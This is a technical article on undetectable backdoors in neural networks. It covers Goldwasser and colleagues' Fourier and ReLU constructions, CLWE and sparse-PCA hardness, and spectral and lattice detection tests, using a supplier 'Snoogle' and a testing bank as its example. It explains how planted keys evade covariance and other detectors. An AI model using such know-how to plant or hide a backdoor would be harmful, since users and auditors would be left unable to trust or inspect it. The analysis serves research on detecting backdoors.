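The original hardness result for CLWE requires even finer layers, at most about 1.25/√*n* standard deviations apart, where *n* is the number of coordinates in the hidden problem. For *n* = 100, this is an eighth of a standard deviation, and the variance differs from 1 by about 1 part in 10⁵⁴², too small a difference to register in ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits.

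The covariance matrix contains only variances and covariances, and the backdoor barely changes these. Perpendicular to the secret direction, the weights are exactly Gaussian and independent of their position along it. Their variance along it is almost the same as for weights without a backdoor. No eigenvector therefore points towards the secret direction, and whitening does not help because the variance is already almost equal in every direction.

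A tester could add SPECTRE's check for excess variation in quadratic functions, which involves fourth powers. The average fourth power is 3 for a standard Gaussian and about 3.000007 for the whole-number variable.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) found no eigenvalues outside the range expected of honest weights, but did not show that the networks tested were large enough for the cryptographic guarantee to be meaningful.

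### Finding the direction for the histogram

A histogram of the whole-number variable would have bars only at 0, ±1, ±2 and so on. Bruna and colleagues prove that when the layers are thin, the total variation distance between the pancakes and the Gaussian is more than 0.5. Someone who knew the secret direction could therefore distinguish the two from a single weight vector with an advantage of more than 0.5.

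A tester who plots the wrong direction sees almost no trace of the layers, because any direction other than the secret one mixes the layered coordinate with ordinary Gaussian variation, which blurs the bars. In the whole-number example, a histogram drawn 30 degrees away from the secret direction is a bell curve with a ripple of about 1.4 per cent. At 45 degrees, the ripple is about 0.01 per cent.

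The closer together the layers are, the smaller the error in direction needed to blur them in a histogram. In 100 dimensions, with layers an eighth of a standard deviation apart, a histogram along a direction only 5 degrees from the right one has a ripple of about 1 part in 7,000. A random direction would usually be more than 80 degrees off. The tester would have to try more than 10¹⁰⁰ directions to be sure of plotting one within 5 degrees of the right one.

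Song proves that, with unlimited computing power, an exhaustive search over directions would find the secret one using a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the dimension. The weights of a large enough network therefore contain evidence of the backdoor, which is computationally but not statistically undetectable. Song also notes that a modest neural network could represent the pattern once someone knew the direction, so the difficulty is entirely in learning it from samples.

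### Tests based on averages

A tester could try statistics other than the covariance, and the statistical query model covers a large class of them. In this model, an algorithm chooses a function and receives its average over the data distribution, up to a small error, without seeing individual samples. A spectral test fits this model because every entry of a covariance matrix is an average of products. In 100 dimensions, the test needs 5,050 such averages.

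Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians*, studied a distribution whose layers are unevenly spaced so that its low moments match the Gaussian's exactly. (The *k*-th moment is the average *k*-th power.) For example, a variable that equals 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each, has variance 1 and fourth moment 3, like a standard Gaussian. The odd moments of both are 0, so they first differ in the sixth moment, which is 9 for this variable and 15 for the Gaussian.

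If the layered direction is secret, a tester who relies on sixth moments must consider products of six coordinates, of which there are about 1.6 billion in 100 dimensions. With *g* layers, an attacker can match the first 2*g* − 1 moments, and the number of products at the next level grows roughly as *n*<sup>2*g*</sup>. The 2016 lower bound shows that statistical query algorithms have no good shortcut. According to *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022), the number of queries needed to learn such a distribution grows as *n* raised to a multiple of *g*, even if the answers are accurate to within *n* raised to a negative multiple of *g*.

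Bruna and colleagues proved a similar bound for evenly spaced layers. High-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are far from parallel. Pancakes along any two of these directions are almost uncorrelated, so a query that would expose one secret direction gives nearly the Gaussian answer for almost all the others. When the layers are as fine as the hardness theorem requires, an algorithm needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers have exponentially small errors. In practice, averages over *N* weight vectors have much larger errors, of about 1/√*N*.

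The sum-of-squares hierarchy is another broad class of methods, which solve a sequence of increasingly large optimisation problems. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) shows that when the first *k* − 1 moments match, these methods also need at least about *n*<sup>*k*/2</sup> samples to rule out a hidden direction in purely Gaussian data. This holds up to a slowly growing level of the hierarchy.

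These lower bounds require no unproved assumption about lattices. Their weakness is that each covers only one family of algorithms.

### From a backdoor detector to a lattice algorithm

The reduction by Bruna and colleagues turns any efficient detector for Gaussian pancakes into an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems.

The main idea is a way to make a lattice point disappear. Suppose someone has a point *u* + *w*, where *u* is an unknown lattice point and *w* is a short offset, and wants to find *u*. Every lattice has a dual, a second lattice whose vectors have whole-number inner products with the vectors of the first. For any vector *y* in the dual,

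$$\langle y,u+w\rangle=\langle y,u\rangle+\langle y,w\rangle ,$$

and the first term on the right is a whole number. The fractional part of the total therefore depends only on *w*.

For example, the points with whole-number coordinates in the plane form a lattice that is its own dual. If *u* = (2, 1), *w* = (0.1, 0) and *y* = (3, 5), then the inner product of *y* with *u* + *w* = (2.1, 1) is 11.3. Its fractional part is 0.3, which is also the inner product of *y* with *w*.

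If we repeat this with many random vectors *y* and add a little Gaussian noise, we get CLWE samples whose secret direction is the direction of *w*. An algorithm that solved CLWE would find the offset, and subtracting it would give the lattice point. A quantum procedure can then use these solutions to produce shorter and shorter lattice vectors, until they are short enough to solve the original problems. The full proof needs only an algorithm that detects the pattern, even if it can't find the secret.

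The reduction works for every lattice, so a detector that succeeded noticeably often on randomly chosen pancakes would solve lattice problems in the worst case. The result also holds for any polynomial number of samples, so efficient tests would still fail if the bank bought several networks with the same key and examined all their weight vectors.

Gupte and colleagues later found a more direct route, a reduction from LWE to CLWE that runs on a classical computer. It shows that CLWE is hard if a standard lattice problem is hard for classical computers, which is a weaker assumption than hardness for quantum computers.

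### How close the covariance test comes

The reduction by Gupte and colleagues also applies to layers that are much further apart. Bruna and colleagues had shown that the covariance matrix does reveal the pancakes, given a number of samples roughly exponential in γ², where γ is the number of layers per unit of length. If γ is no larger than about √(log *n*), this number is polynomial in *n* and the spectral test is efficient. Gupte and colleagues show that if LWE takes nearly exponential time, CLWE becomes hard when γ is only slightly larger than this, so no efficient test can do much better than the covariance test. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) relies on a similarly strong assumption about LWE and calls it "widely used and consistent with the current state of the art".

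More elaborate statistics have nearly the same limit. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), fitting polynomials of degree proportional to γ² solves CLWE in close to the minimum time that the hardness of LWE implies. In the 2022 backdoor, γ grows with the square root of the number of coordinates in the key, so all of these methods take time exponential in that number.

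A reduction from LWE to CLWE shows that CLWE is at least as hard as LWE, but not that solving LWE would produce a backdoor detector. Gupte and colleagues also reduce CLWE to LWE, but only for secrets from a discrete set. *Beyond LWE* (2026), which works out the consequences of a hypothetical break in lattice cryptography, concludes that the reductions it reviews provide no algorithm for CLWE with general secrets. Breaking LWE could therefore remove one reason to believe the backdoor is undetectable without immediately giving the bank a way to detect it.

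### An algorithm that succeeds when the layers are exact

An efficient algorithm can find the layers if they have no thickness. It also solves related problems on which whole families of spectral methods provably fail, so the failure of a restricted family of tests can be seriously misleading as evidence that a problem is hard.

*Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021) studies data that are Gaussian in every direction except one, where each value is exactly 1 or −1. Low-degree polynomial tests, which include most spectral methods, need about *d*² samples to recover this pattern in *d* dimensions. Sum-of-squares methods provably fail with fewer than about *d*<sup>1.5</sup> (both figures ignore logarithmic factors). The paper's method solves the problem with *d* + 1 samples, and it also finds noiseless Gaussian pancakes with that many.

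They use the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, a method from 1982 for finding fairly short vectors in a lattice. Suppose each sample's coordinate in the secret direction is a whole number *x<sub>i</sub>*, in suitable units. Any *d* + 1 vectors in *d* dimensions satisfy a linear relation: some multiples of them, with multipliers λ<sub>*i*</sub>, add up to zero. The tester can calculate these multipliers from the samples. The same relation must hold along the secret direction, so

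$$\lambda_1x_1+\lambda_2x_2+\dots+\lambda_{d+1}x_{d+1}=0 .$$

The secret direction does not appear in this equation, and the only unknowns are whole numbers. With three samples in the plane, the equation might be

$$x_1+0.41421\ldots\,x_2-1.70710\ldots\,x_3=0 .$$

The whole numbers 3, 1 and 2 satisfy it. If the decimals continue in the right way, the only other solutions are multiples of these. LLL can find such numbers efficiently even when *d* is large, and ordinary linear algebra then gives the secret direction.

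The method does not use averages, so the statistical query bounds do not apply to it. In any case, *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2021), which independently proposed a very similar algorithm, points out that the 2016 bound is vacuous for layers of zero thickness.

The tester would get plenty of samples from Snoogle's network, because the standard analysis of random Fourier features requires more hidden units than input coordinates. If each hidden inner product were exactly a whole number plus one half, a version of the lattice method should recover the key.

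### Why a little noise defeats it

Now suppose the hidden coordinates are only close to whole numbers. The true whole numbers then satisfy the equation only up to a small error that depends on the noise. The tester has to look for whole numbers that almost satisfy it, and there are far too many of these.

With 101 unknowns, each an integer from −3 to 3, there are 7¹⁰¹ combinations, or about 10⁸⁵. If noise shifts the total by one part in a million, more than 10⁷⁰ wrong combinations are likely to fit at least as well as the right one. The right combination can be identified only if the noise is smaller than the gaps between the possible totals, which shrink exponentially as the dimension grows.

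LLL also finds only an approximately shortest vector, which can be up to about 2<sup>*d*/2</sup> times longer than the shortest one. It is therefore guaranteed to find the right vector only if the wrong ones are longer by more than this factor. The gap is large enough when the layers are exact, but not when they have even a little thickness.

Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving linear equations, has the same weakness. It solves LWE easily when every equation is exact, but it combines equations many times, and each combination amplifies small errors. Covariance estimates are much less sensitive to random errors in individual samples, which tend to average out.

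The backdoor can tolerate noise because a cosine changes gradually. If the key shifts a wave by 2.501 turns instead of 2.5, the sign still reverses and the value is only slightly off. The construction by Goldwasser and colleagues needs the error to be smaller than some fixed power of 1/*d*, so that the errors cannot add up to change the sign of the total. The known lattice attacks need it to be exponentially small. For *d* = 100, an error of 1/*d*³ is one in a million, while 2<sup>−*d*</sup> is about 10⁻³⁰. The hardness theorem covers thicknesses that shrink only polynomially, so the layers can be thin enough for the key to work and still too thick for LLL to find.

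Even with perfectly thin layers, rounding might protect Snoogle. The proof by Zadik and colleagues keeps about *d*⁴(log *d*)² binary digits of each multiplier, which is over two billion for *d* = 100. The algorithm may work with far fewer in practice, but networks usually store each weight in 32 or fewer binary digits, and the rounding errors act as noise.

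## When is a planted direction too weak for its eigenvalue to stand out?

The backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues designed for random ReLU networks adds variance to the weights in one secret direction, which is what spectral tests are meant to detect. But the tester has only one weight vector per hidden unit. With so few, chance alone makes some directions look far more variable than they are, often by more than the backdoor adds.

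### The backdoored ReLU network

In the honest version of this network, each of the *m* hidden units has a vector *g<sub>i</sub>* of *d* independent standard Gaussian weights. The unit outputs its inner product with the input if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. The network approves a loan if the average output exceeds a threshold τ:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\langle g_i,x\rangle\big)>\tau .$$

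Training sets only τ. The attacker leaves the training alone but draws the weight vectors from a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix

$$I+\theta vv^{\top}.$$

The secret direction *v* is a unit vector with only *k* of its *d* coordinates nonzero. The weights have variance 1 + θ along *v* and variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to it.

For an ordinary input of length 1, the inner products have a standard deviation of about 1, and the average output is about 0.40. Adding the key, λ*v*, to the input makes the inner products vary more. The ReLU units set negative inner products to zero, so the average output rises and can cross the threshold. The key can therefore only turn refusals into approvals.

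This attack is weak, and is of interest mainly because a spectral test can miss it. The proof requires λ to be larger than 1/θ, so at θ = 0.3 the change must be more than three times as long as the input. Suppose λ = 4 and the original input has no component along *v*. The key then raises the average output from 0.40 to 1.86, but adding any vector of length 4 at right angles to both *v* and the input raises it to 1.64 without a key. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the 2022 paper does not analyse what an attacker could achieve without the key. Goldwasser and colleagues offer the construction as a second example of their method and say they made no effort to optimise it.

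### How far chance spreads the eigenvalues

Suppose the network has 10,000 hidden units and its inputs have 2,500 coordinates. If the network has no backdoor, the true variance of the weights is 1 in every direction, so every eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix is 1. The tester estimates this matrix from 10,000 vectors, and chance shifts each entry by about 1/√10,000 = 0.01.

These errors are small, but there are 6.25 million of them, and their squares add up to about 625. For a symmetric matrix, the sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, so the squared distances of the 2,500 eigenvalues from 1 also add up to about 625. The average squared distance is therefore about 0.25, which makes the typical distance about 0.5.

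Marchenko and Pastur worked out the full distribution in 1967. If *m*/*d* = γ² and both numbers are large, the eigenvalues of pure noise have the density

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{2\pi x}\sqrt{(b-x)(x-a)},\qquad a=\Big(1-\frac1\gamma\Big)^2,\quad b=\Big(1+\frac1\gamma\Big)^2 .$$

In the example, γ = 2, so the eigenvalues range from 0.25 to 2.25. The largest eigenvalue typically varies by only about 0.005 between honest networks, according to an earlier formula quoted in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, 2005).

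The estimated variance along the top eigenvector is 2.25, even though the true value is 1, because this eigenvector is the direction in the 2,500-dimensional space in which the errors happen to reinforce one another most. If the tester chose a direction before seeing the weights, the estimate would be off by only about 0.014.

### The threshold for the top eigenvalue

A backdoor with θ = 0.3 gives the secret direction a variance of 1.3, and about 700 of the noise eigenvalues are larger than that. One might expect the backdoor to become visible only when its variance exceeds 2.25, but the actual threshold is lower. Baik and colleagues proved that if one true eigenvalue is 1 + θ and the others are 1, the largest estimated eigenvalue separates from the noise when

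$$\theta>\frac1\gamma=\sqrt{\frac dm},$$

and that it then appears close to

$$(1+\theta)\Big(1+\frac{d}{m\,\theta}\Big).$$

With 10,000 weight vectors in 2,500 dimensions, the threshold is θ = 0.5.

| Extra variance θ | True variance along *v* | Largest estimated eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 1 | 2.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.27 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.38 |

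At θ = 1, the true variance of 2 lies within the range of the noise, yet the largest eigenvalue is 2.5. It is higher because the top eigenvector is tilted about 39 degrees from *v*, towards directions where chance has added variance, so it picks up both the planted variance and some of the chance variance. At θ = 0.3, the planted variance is too small for this combination to exceed the noise. The top eigenvector is then nearly perpendicular to *v*, and neither it nor its eigenvalue helps the tester.

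Baik and colleagues proved their theorem for complex-valued Gaussian data and conjectured that the threshold is the same for real-valued data, such as network weights. Later work confirmed this.

A wider network would have a lower threshold, but only slightly, because the threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of units. Detecting θ = 0.3 would take about 28,000 units instead of 10,000. Whitening wouldn't help, because the honest variance is already the same in every direction. A method like SPECTRE would have no clean majority to learn from, because the attacker draws every weight vector from the altered distribution.

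### Searching for a few coordinates

Testing the top eigenvalue makes no use of the fact that *v* involves only *k* coordinates. If θ = 0.3 and the extra variance is spread evenly over three coordinates, each of the three has variance 1.10. The tester can read the variances off the diagonal of the estimated covariance matrix. Each estimate has a typical error of √(2/10,000), or 0.014, so 1.10 is seven typical errors above the normal value of 1. Among 2,500 estimates whose true variance is 1, the largest would be only about 1.05. The three coordinates therefore stand out even though the largest eigenvalue looks normal.

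This gets harder as the key involves more coordinates:

| Coordinates in the key | Variance of each | Excess, in typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.10 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 1.006 | 0.4 |

If the key has 50 coordinates, their variances are too small to identify them. Each has a variance of 1.006, and about a third of the honest coordinates have a higher estimated variance by chance. The off-diagonal entries are not much more useful. Any two of the key's coordinates have a covariance of 0.006, but the typical estimation error is 0.01, and only 1,225 of about three million pairs are informative.

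In general, each coordinate in the key has extra variance θ/*k*, and the estimation error is about 1/√*m*. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the coordinate test works when θ is above *k*/√*m*, while the top eigenvalue stands out only when θ is above √*d*/√*m*. The coordinate test can therefore detect a smaller θ if the key involves fewer than √*d* coordinates (50 in this example).

### Easy, hard and impossible

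Statisticians call the problem of finding such a direction sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). In *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, Berthet and Rigollet (2013) compared what an efficient test can detect with what any test can detect.

With unlimited computing power, a tester could take every set of *k* coordinates, find the direction of greatest variance within each set, and check whether the largest of these variances is suspiciously high. This avoids most of the noise because it never considers directions that involve more than *k* coordinates. But there are about 10¹⁰⁵ ways to choose 50 coordinates out of 2,500, which is far too many to check.

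Berthet and Rigollet also studied an efficient test that replaces this search with a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve in polynomial time. It needs a stronger signal, by a factor of roughly √*k*. The result is three zones, shown here without constants and logarithms for keys with fewer than √*d* coordinates:

| Extra variance θ | Can a test detect it? |
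|---|---|
| Above *k*/√*m* | Yes, efficiently |
| Between √(*k*/*m*) and *k*/√*m* | Yes, by exhaustive search, but nobody knows an efficient test |
| Below √(*k*/*m*) | No, however much computing the test uses |

In the middle zone, the weights contain enough evidence to reveal the backdoor, but no known efficient algorithm can use it. The backdoor is therefore statistically detectable, though it may be computationally undetectable.

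For 50 coordinates and 10,000 weight vectors, the boundaries in the table are 0.07 and 0.5, so θ = 0.3 appears to be in the middle zone. However, the table's boundaries omit constants that matter at this size. Berthet and Rigollet's guarantee for the exhaustive search includes a factor of 15. For error rates of 5 per cent, it would require θ above 3, but their theorem covers only values below 1. The theory describes how the boundaries move as networks grow, but not exactly where a particular network falls relative to them.

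It also exposes a problem with the 2022 lemma by Goldwasser and colleagues as written, which allows θ to be any constant when *m* grows in proportion to *d*. The hardness theorem that the lemma cites requires θ to stay below the boundary *k*/√*m*. If *k* grows more slowly than √*d*, this boundary shrinks towards zero, and any fixed θ eventually falls in the easy zone. In the example, a key with seven coordinates has a boundary of about 0.07. The attacker must therefore reduce θ as the network grows, and since λ must exceed 1/θ, the change to the input must get longer.

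### From hidden groups to hidden directions

The evidence that the middle zone is hard comes from the planted clique conjecture. The conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably detect a clique (a group of fully linked points) of far fewer than √*n* points hidden in a random graph of *n* points. Berthet and Rigollet showed how to turn such a graph into a set of data vectors, so that an efficient test for weak sparse directions would also detect these small cliques.

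The construction starts with a table whose rows stand for some of the points in a graph and whose columns stand for others. Each entry is 1 if the two points are linked and −1 if they are not. A coin toss decides whether to reverse all the signs in a column, and the column then becomes one data vector. In a graph with no planted clique, every entry is an independent coin toss, so the variance is 1 in every direction.

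With a clique, however, each member's column has equal entries in all the other members' rows. Suppose ten rows and 5 per cent of the columns belong to members. In the direction that gives equal weight to those ten rows and zero weight to the rest, the members' columns have an average square of 10 and the other columns have an average square of 1. The variance in this direction is therefore 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45, which makes the clique a sparse direction with θ = 0.45.

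This argument does not quite cover the backdoor, because the vectors it uses contain only 1s and −1s. It rules out efficient tests that work for a broad family of distributions, but the bank only needs a test that works for Gaussian weights. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (Brennan and Bresler, 2019) proved a version for Gaussian data that matches the best known algorithms. Brennan and Bresler noticed that a table of links resembles a covariance matrix more than a set of data vectors, since a clique affects both rows and columns. Their reduction first turns the graph into an estimated covariance matrix and then generates Gaussian vectors to match it.

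A graph has no links from a point to itself, so the diagonal of its table contains no information about the clique. But a planted direction raises the diagonal entries for its own coordinates, and the coordinate test uses this signal. This made the reduction difficult, because it has to add the signal in the right places even though the clique's members are unknown. Brennan and Bresler do this by hiding the table inside a larger one.

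They conclude that if the conjecture holds, no polynomial-time test can detect θ much below *k*/√*m* when *k* is well below both √*m* and √*d*. This result allows the number of coordinates and the signal strength to vary slightly. For very sparse keys, they also prove hardness in the standard model from a much weaker assumption. If cliques of up to *n*<sup>α</sup> points are hard to detect, for some α no larger than one half, then efficient tests can't detect keys with up to about *m*<sup>α/3</sup> coordinates in the middle zone. So even if someone finds a better clique algorithm, the sparsest keys might stay hidden. But even with α at one half, *m*<sup>α/3</sup> is less than 5 for a network with 10,000 units, so the result is mostly of theoretical interest.

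### How well the clique conjecture has held up

In the clique problem, a tester can detect a clique from the largest eigenvalue of the table of links if the clique has more than about √*n* members in a graph of *n* points, or 100 members when *n* is 10,000. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques*, give an algorithm that finds cliques about a third of that size in roughly the time it takes to multiply two matrices. Slower versions find smaller cliques, but each halving of the clique size multiplies the running time by almost *n*. These algorithms therefore take polynomial time for cliques of any fixed fraction of √*n*, but not for cliques that grow more slowly than √*n*.

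Kunisky and Mao report that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for those smaller cliques, despite decades of effort. Statistical query algorithms and low-degree polynomials provably fail on them. The results for sum-of-squares methods are slightly weaker and leave a narrow gap just below √*n*. These results concern particular families of algorithms, and the success of LLL on Gaussian pancakes with exact layers shows that such evidence can mislead.

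### A larger advantage than cryptographers accept

Even if the conjecture is true, it gives a weaker guarantee than the lattice assumption does for random Fourier features, because it allows a non-negligible advantage. Counting edges gives such an advantage for planted cliques.

In a graph of 10,000 points, a clique of 30 adds about 220 links on average to the usual 25 million. Chance typically changes the total by about 3,500, so the count is poor evidence, but it still gives an advantage of about 0.025. For a clique of *K* points, the advantage is roughly

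$$\frac{K^2}{2\sqrt{\pi}\,n}.$$

If *K* is *n*<sup>0.4</sup>, this advantage shrinks only as fast as *n*<sup>−0.2</sup>. Nagda and Raghavendra (2025) proved in *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique* that if the conjecture holds, no efficient test can do noticeably better than counting links. (They define advantage as twice the value used here.) They assume only that no efficient test has an advantage above a fixed constant. This fits with Hirahara and Shimizu (2024), who showed in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* that versions of the conjecture with small and large success probabilities are equivalent. The conjecture therefore limits the advantage quite tightly, but not to a negligible amount.

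The ReLU backdoor has a similar leak, which a spectral test can exploit by using the sum of the eigenvalues instead of the largest one. This sum is the total variance of the coordinates, so the tester can compute it by adding the squares of all 25 million weights and dividing by 10,000. For an honest network, the squares add up to about 25 million, give or take 7,000. A backdoor with θ = 0.3 adds about 3,000 to that total, whether the key involves three coordinates or 50.

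If the tester flags every network whose total is more than 1,500 above normal, the advantage is about 0.17, which is far too small to show that a single network is backdoored. But with 50 backdoored networks from Snoogle, the average excess would be about three times its typical error, which is good evidence that the supplier is cheating. To keep this advantage small, the attacker again has to reduce θ. At the boundary of the easy zone, the advantage is about 0.28*k*/√*d*. If *k* grows more slowly than √*d*, this tends to zero, but not faster than every inverse power of *d*.

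### Too small a change, or almost none

The covariance test misses the two white-box backdoors for different reasons. In the ReLU network, the covariance changes too little for the tester to find the direction. Someone who knew *v* could confirm the backdoor by measuring the variance along it, which at θ = 0.3 would be about 1.3, above the normal value by 20 times the typical error. In the Fourier network, the covariance hardly changes, so even someone who knew the secret direction would measure a normal variance along it and would need a histogram to see the layers.

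More data therefore helps with the ReLU networks but not with the Fourier networks. Suppose Snoogle sold the bank ten ReLU networks with the same key and θ = 0.3. If the bank pooled their 100,000 weight vectors, the noise eigenvalues would reach only 1.34. The backdoor's eigenvalue would appear at 1.41, so the ordinary spectral test would find it. With ten Fourier networks, the difference in variance would still be far too small to measure.

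## Do the proofs apply to deep networks that are trained and used?

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability only for networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights keep their random starting values. Most networks in use have many layers, and training changes the weights in all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box constructions a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoors would still work after further training by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps.

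In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues extended the proof that backdoors can be undetectable to a class of deep networks. Their proof holds even against testers with unlimited computing power. But few networks in use meet its three conditions, and the backdoor gives its owner a different kind of control.

### Three conditions on a deep network

Suppose the first layer turns *n* input numbers into *m* output numbers. The theorem requires the following:

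- The first layer multiplies the input by a table of random Gaussian weights that training never changes, and *m* is much smaller than *n*.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. Inputs that are far apart must give outputs that are far apart, and inputs that are close together must give outputs that are close together.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

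If *g* stands for everything after the first layer, the requirement about distances is that for any two vectors *u* and *v*,

$$\alpha\,\|u-v\|\le\|g(u)-g(v)\|\le\beta\,\|u-v\| .$$

The theorem is most useful when the distortion, the ratio β/α, is small. Ordinary ReLU units break the theorem's condition because they map every negative number to 0. Leaky ReLU units satisfy it because they multiply negative numbers by a small constant, such as 0.01. No later layer may have fewer outputs than inputs, because such a layer would map some distant vectors to the same point.

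Bogdanov and colleagues defend each condition separately. Random compressing layers are a standard way to shrink data while roughly preserving distances, some researchers limit how much a network can stretch distances to make it more robust, and computers already store data as discrete values. Still, the combination is unusual. A standard image classifier has a trained first layer, ordinary ReLU or similar units, and one output per category.

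### Distant inputs with nearly identical outputs

The key is a list of *n* numbers, each 1 or −1. Adding it to any input leaves the network's output almost unchanged.

Suppose one first-layer unit has the weights 0.9, −1.4, −0.2 and 0.31, and the key is (1, 1, −1, 1). Adding the key to any input changes the unit's weighted sum by 0.9 − 1.4 + 0.2 + 0.31 = 0.01. Raising the first pixel alone by 1 would change it by 0.9. In a backdoored network, the same key almost cancels out in every first-layer unit. The later layers then receive nearly the same vector with or without the key, and they can't amplify the small difference much.

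A change of 1 in each pixel is barely visible, but the key holder can add a large multiple of the key. If the key changes a unit's total by a billionth, adding 50 times the key changes it by 50 billionths.

In the 2022 backdoors, by contrast, a relatively small change to the input flips the classifier's decision. Snoogle could not use the 2026 backdoor to turn a refused loan into an approved one. It could make the network treat an altered input as if nothing had changed, which might matter in a system that compares images by the network's outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues warn of both missed detections and false matches. But the key holder can't make two arbitrary pictures match, because the second must be the first plus a multiple of the key.

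An honest developer could use the same property to prove who trained the model, by planting a key and revealing it later. Anyone could check the proof by running the model on the key and on a list of zeros and seeing whether the outputs nearly agree.

### Why unlimited computing power hardly helps

Honest networks of this type already contain keys. For an honest first layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists of 1s and −1s. A typical list changes each output by about 10, but there are so many lists that, on average, about 140 of them change every output by less than 0.02. The attacker's advantage is knowing one of these lists, which an ordinary user has no efficient way to find.

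A tester with unlimited time could find all the lists, but this would not show that anyone had planted one. The only evidence is in how many there are. The number varies from one honest layer to another, and backdoored layers tend to have slightly more. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this variation is small, which limits the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models to order

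$$\sqrt{m/n}$$

up to logarithmic factors.

If *n* is 10,000 and *m* is 100, this expression equals 0.1. At that distance, no detector could be right more than 55 per cent of the time on an even mix of honest and backdoored models, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The theorem's logarithmic factor would raise the distance to about 0.21 and the limit to 61 per cent, and an unspecified constant could raise or lower both figures.

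The covariance matrix also fails to reveal this backdoor, because the layer has too few weight vectors. Honest weights have variance 1 along every direction, while backdoored weights have almost none along the key. A spectral test would find this as an eigenvalue near zero if the layer had more weight vectors than coordinates, but a compressing layer has fewer. In the example, 100 vectors can vary in at most 100 of the 10,000 directions, so even an honest network has at least 9,900 eigenvalues of zero, and the low variance along the key does not stand out.

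The bound is nearly tight, because Bogdanov and colleagues also give a simple test that comes close to it. The test adds up the squares of all the first-layer weights, and it has a small advantage against the ReLU backdoor too. For an honest layer with 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, the total is about 1,000,000, give or take 1,400. A backdoored layer's total is about 100 lower, because one direction contributes almost nothing. The test's advantage on a single network is therefore only about 0.03. With around 1,800 backdoored networks from the same supplier, the average shortfall would be three times its typical error.

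The theorem covers one network with a freshly chosen key. If Snoogle used the same key in many networks, the bank could pool their weight vectors. With slightly more than 100 networks of this size, it would have more vectors than coordinates. Honest vectors would then vary at least a little in every direction, but backdoored vectors would have almost no variance in one direction, which would reveal the key.

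### How much the key is worth

Bogdanov and colleagues define backdoor strength as a ratio that measures how much the key helps. They take the smallest output distance that an efficient attacker without the key can achieve between two different inputs, and divide it by the largest output distance within the key holder's pairs. A strength above 1 means that the key holder's pairs have closer outputs than any pair an efficient attacker can find without the key.

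Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, the strength is at least about

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\times\text{distortion}} ,$$

ignoring constants and smaller factors. For 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, the formula gives about 10²⁷ before accounting for distortion. Ten layers of leaky ReLU units with a constant of 0.01 could multiply the distortion by up to 10²⁰, which would still leave a strength of about 10⁷. Strong compression therefore helps the attacker twice, since it makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect.

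Bogdanov and colleagues write that the 2022 Fourier backdoor has a strength below 1, meaning that someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation.

This seems to conflict with the 2022 paper's claim that the key changes the input far less than natural adversarial examples do, but the figure of √*d* for natural examples is an upper limit. It comes from theorems showing that most inputs lie within roughly that distance of any non-trivial classifier's decision boundary, so much closer adversarial examples may exist.

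A rough calculation suggests that they do exist in random Fourier features networks. If an input moves a distance *r*, the correlation between its old and new cosines is exp(−2π²*r*²). At *r* = 0.5, this is less than 1 per cent, so the new prediction is almost unrelated to the old one. By comparison, a key that creates layers an eighth of a standard deviation apart has a length of 8.

Collins and colleagues provide some evidence for this in their September 2026 tests of the Fourier backdoor. In one network, the real key flipped 87 per cent of predictions and a random fake key flipped 49 per cent. They take the difference as a sign that the backdoor responds to its own key. But the 49 per cent rate also means that someone who could query the classifier would need only about two random changes, on average, to flip a prediction. The real key works more reliably and needs no queries, but people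 without it can also flip predictions.

### The Fashion-MNIST experiment

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small deep network that meets their conditions and trained it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Each picture has 784 pixels, which the frozen first layer compresses to 256 numbers. The network turns each picture into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of similar pictures. It does not output a category because a ten-category output would need a compressing layer near the end, which the theorem does not allow.

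To test the embeddings, they trained a linear classifier on them. It classified about 89 per cent of the test pictures correctly, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models. They then added a multiple of the key to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than a randomly chosen boot's was. To keep the altered pixels within the permitted range, they had to make all the pictures greyer, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5 per cent.

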